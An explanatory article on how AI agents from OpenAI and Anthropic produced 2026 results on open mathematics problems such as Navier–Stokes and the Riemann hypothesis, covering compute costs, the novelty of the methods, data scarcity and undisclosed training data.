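OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to these equations can break down without any outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the hard problems, so it moved agents there from the others and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. They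 also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

The successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. It reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. That output was about nine times as long as all the mathematics papers on arXiv, which the earlier estimate put at 14 billion tokens. All the problems together used about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

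The Euler solution shows one way around the shortage of solved examples. Other agents had written it a few days earlier, so the agents working on Navier–Stokes had a complete solution to a closely related problem. AlphaProof had also prepared for hard problems by solving easier variants, but it learned from them by adjusting its parameters, whereas OpenAI describes putting the Euler solution only in the agents' prompts.

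### 372 problems from a list of 4,000

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems and said its model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

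Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later and compiled its main figures:

| Measure | Share or number | Approximate number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a result, out of about 4,000 tried | 9% | 372 |
| Solved in full | 63% of 372 | 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of 372 | 100 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% of 372 | 156 |
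| Counterexamples | 21% of 372 | 78 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | |
| Proofs repaired | 14 | |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each of the 372 results cost nearly 11 times that, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Even then, the Navier–Stokes proof took hundreds of times as many tokens as the upper estimate for a typical October result.

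The withdrawals and repairs come to less than 5 per cent of the 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. More errors may surface in the proofs that have no Lean version. At the time of the review, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Mismatches of this kind had already produced false successes in the Erdős and OEIS experiments.

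### From a quarter of the strip to the whole Riemann hypothesis

One of the October papers made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some trivial exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width within that range. In 199 pages, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the range.

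A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x. The October result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, those limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. OpenAI says the proof of the October result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. The proof has a complete Lean version.

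On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, more than the agents had written for Fermat's Last Theorem. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel describes the method as similar to how a research team works. The agents propose a strategy, split the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one, while some agents supervise others and abandon unpromising approaches. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work.

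Few experts doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, since computers had checked the first 12 trillion zeros. The problem bears on data scarcity because a century of work had produced many partial results but no proof for a model to imitate.

### Which problems the models solve

Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* a few days after the August results and expected the post to go out of date quickly. He observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding a counterexample. This was true of the unit distance conjecture, the Ramsey result, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Alpöge had disproved in July. It was also true of one of the August results, the construction of a non-sofic group, which answered a question from 1999. A group is a set whose members combine by fixed rules, and a sofic group is one that simpler groups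 can approximate well in a certain sense.

Gowers warned that "counterexample" is harder to define than it looks. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this says that there is a number N beyond which the statement always holds, so his proof could be described as finding an N with a special property. But he took an arbitrary large odd number and showed that it is a sum of three primes, and the value of N came out of the details at the end. Whether a result counts as a counterexample depends on which part of the statement contains the difficulty.

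He also argued that the models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because they work much faster than people and would otherwise be producing a flood of results.

Within two months there was one. Most of the October results are general proofs, and 21 per cent are counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis result is also a proof of a universal statement. Any advantage the models had in finding counterexamples was therefore either temporary or partly due to which problems become famous. But the models got no result on 91 per cent of the October problems, so Gowers's question about where they remain weak is still open.

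Models also do better in number theory and combinatorics than in other fields, according to both Quanta Magazine and the Erdős experiments. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, but OpenAI has not published success rates by area, so it is unclear whether this gap has closed.

### How new the methods were

Mathematicians thought highly of the unit distance proof. Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then left academia for OpenAI, called the construction intimidating. The model used algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to this problem before. Within days, four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove another conjecture of Erdős for the real numbers.

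But the tools were not new. Erdős's grid relied on the arithmetic of sums of two squares, and the model found a more powerful structure of the same general kind. Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* describes this as a surprising combination of existing ideas. Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, credits the model's knowledge of a great many techniques and its patience in following paths that a person might dismiss.

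Several of the August results also drew on recent work. The improved limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space depends on an argument Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. The key step in constructing the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Miller accused the company of plagiarism, and that OpenAI corrected its claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the non-sofic proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

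One of the October papers proved that certain exceptional zeros, called Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist, a result number theorists had sought for decades. Ben Green of Oxford soon produced an elegant version of the proof through conversations with Astra, adding that "no human originality is claimed". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, then used AI models to reduce the proof to three pages with more elementary and classical tools. If three pages of mostly classical mathematics are enough, specialists had long had the tools they needed but had not found how to combine them.

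Opinions differ on whether combining known ideas counts as a real advance, but it helps with data scarcity here, as in the Erdős experiment, because the model needs published techniques rather than solved examples of the problem. The evidence is weaker for problems that require a technique nobody has written down, because experts are still reading the hundreds of machine proofs. The millions of lines behind the Riemann hypothesis may contain new methods that no one has identified.

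### What took the place of solved examples

In place of solved examples, the models could draw on techniques learned in pretraining, skill gained from RL on other problems, and search while working on the problem itself.

Knowledge from pretraining has the clearest support. Besides the sources that experts traced, Alpöge reported an informal experiment in which a public version of Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours. The model had a generic prompt and no internet access, so it could not look up the 2016 and 2019 papers or OpenAI's solutions. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* cautions that nobody has published a like-for-like comparison. Alpöge also works for OpenAI's main competitor, and the ten problems were a favourable sample because another model had just solved them. Still, the result suggests that the necessary techniques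 were already in the parameters of models from two companies.

Pretraining can't easily explain why ability rose so fast, however. OpenAI's August model had not solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but its successor solved one in early September. Meanwhile, mathematicians added perhaps one per cent to the stock of papers on arXiv, so new human text on research mathematics cannot account for much of the improvement. Possible causes include a larger model, better use of the same text, RL and machine-written training data. eWeek quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, as noting that mathematics offers a model right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited synthetic practice. Such practice is the most natural explanation, given how much RL improved smaller models, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm it.

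The importance of search varied from case to case. In the June test, adding a council of other models to ChatGPT-5.5 Pro raised its score by about two problems out of ten. The Navier–Stokes proof took an enormous search, and OpenAI says that consolidating ideas from different groups guided the group that succeeded. The typical October result needed only one agent and a few hours, so most of the open problems the model could solve did not require a large swarm.

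Sometimes a model has the ability but does not use it. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs then in their early twenties, began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that it made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, and did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. Son and colleagues had seen open models give up in the same way. Some failures that seem to come from missing data may instead come from a learned tendency to give up, which is much easier to correct.

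### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI has not said what text its internal models were pretrained on, which problems it used for RL or how it graded the attempts. The October release includes the prompts for only ten of the proofs, with a condensed summary of the model's reasoning on each. Anthropic has not published Claude's training data either. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how much research mathematics the models were trained on, though they can check the proofs.

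The dispute over Navier–Stokes raised the possibility that models could be trained on mathematicians' unpublished work, which the scarcity argument does not consider. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems with help from Codex and Claude, and their drafts were in their Codex sessions. The Pioneer reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. He said he was not making an accusation.

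OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The two sides' proofs differ substantially. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force, and OpenAI recognises their priority on that result. OpenAI's agents showed that such a fluid can break down without a force. In November, the pair posted a proof that the full Navier–Stokes equations can break down without a force, which is stronger than OpenAI's September result.

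According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Other users' conversations may therefore enter training. A mathematician's conversation with a model can contain unpublished lemmas, corrections and failed attempts, the record of mathematical work that Frieder and colleagues could not find in any dataset. If many researchers use models this way, companies may have a private supply of research mathematics that counts of web pages and arXiv papers miss. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is or whether it affected the 2026 results.

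### A refuted barrier without a scaling law

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the results up to July 2026 as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Solving a single famous problem is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot solve research problems without solved examples of them, which is how readers could interpret the scarcity argument of Yang and colleagues.

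Establishing a scaling law requires repeated measurements in which only one input, such as computing power, changes. The 2026 results do not provide such measurements. The models changed from month to month, their size and training are secret, and the cost of computing power per solved problem ranged from a few hundred dollars to millions.

The problems also changed. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9 per cent success rate with the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lists presumably differed in difficulty, and solving 9 per cent of a hard list can take more ability than solving 45 per cent of an easy one. The ten August results have no success rate because OpenAI did not publish the number of failures.

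Selection also distorts the costs, as it did in DeepMind's Erdős experiment. A company that counts only its successes understates the cost of each one, and readers can't tell from its figures how many more problems it would solve by doubling its spending.

OpenAI could measure this by giving the same model the 4,000 problems on the October list again with, for example, a tenth and ten times the computing power, and plotting the share solved. Adamczewski's experiments on the OEIS conjectures did this on a smaller scale and found a steady gain for each tenfold increase in spending. Without such a curve, Brown's remark that computing power per problem is far from its limit remains a forecast, and nobody can tell how many of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems need a longer search and how many need an idea that is not in the literature.
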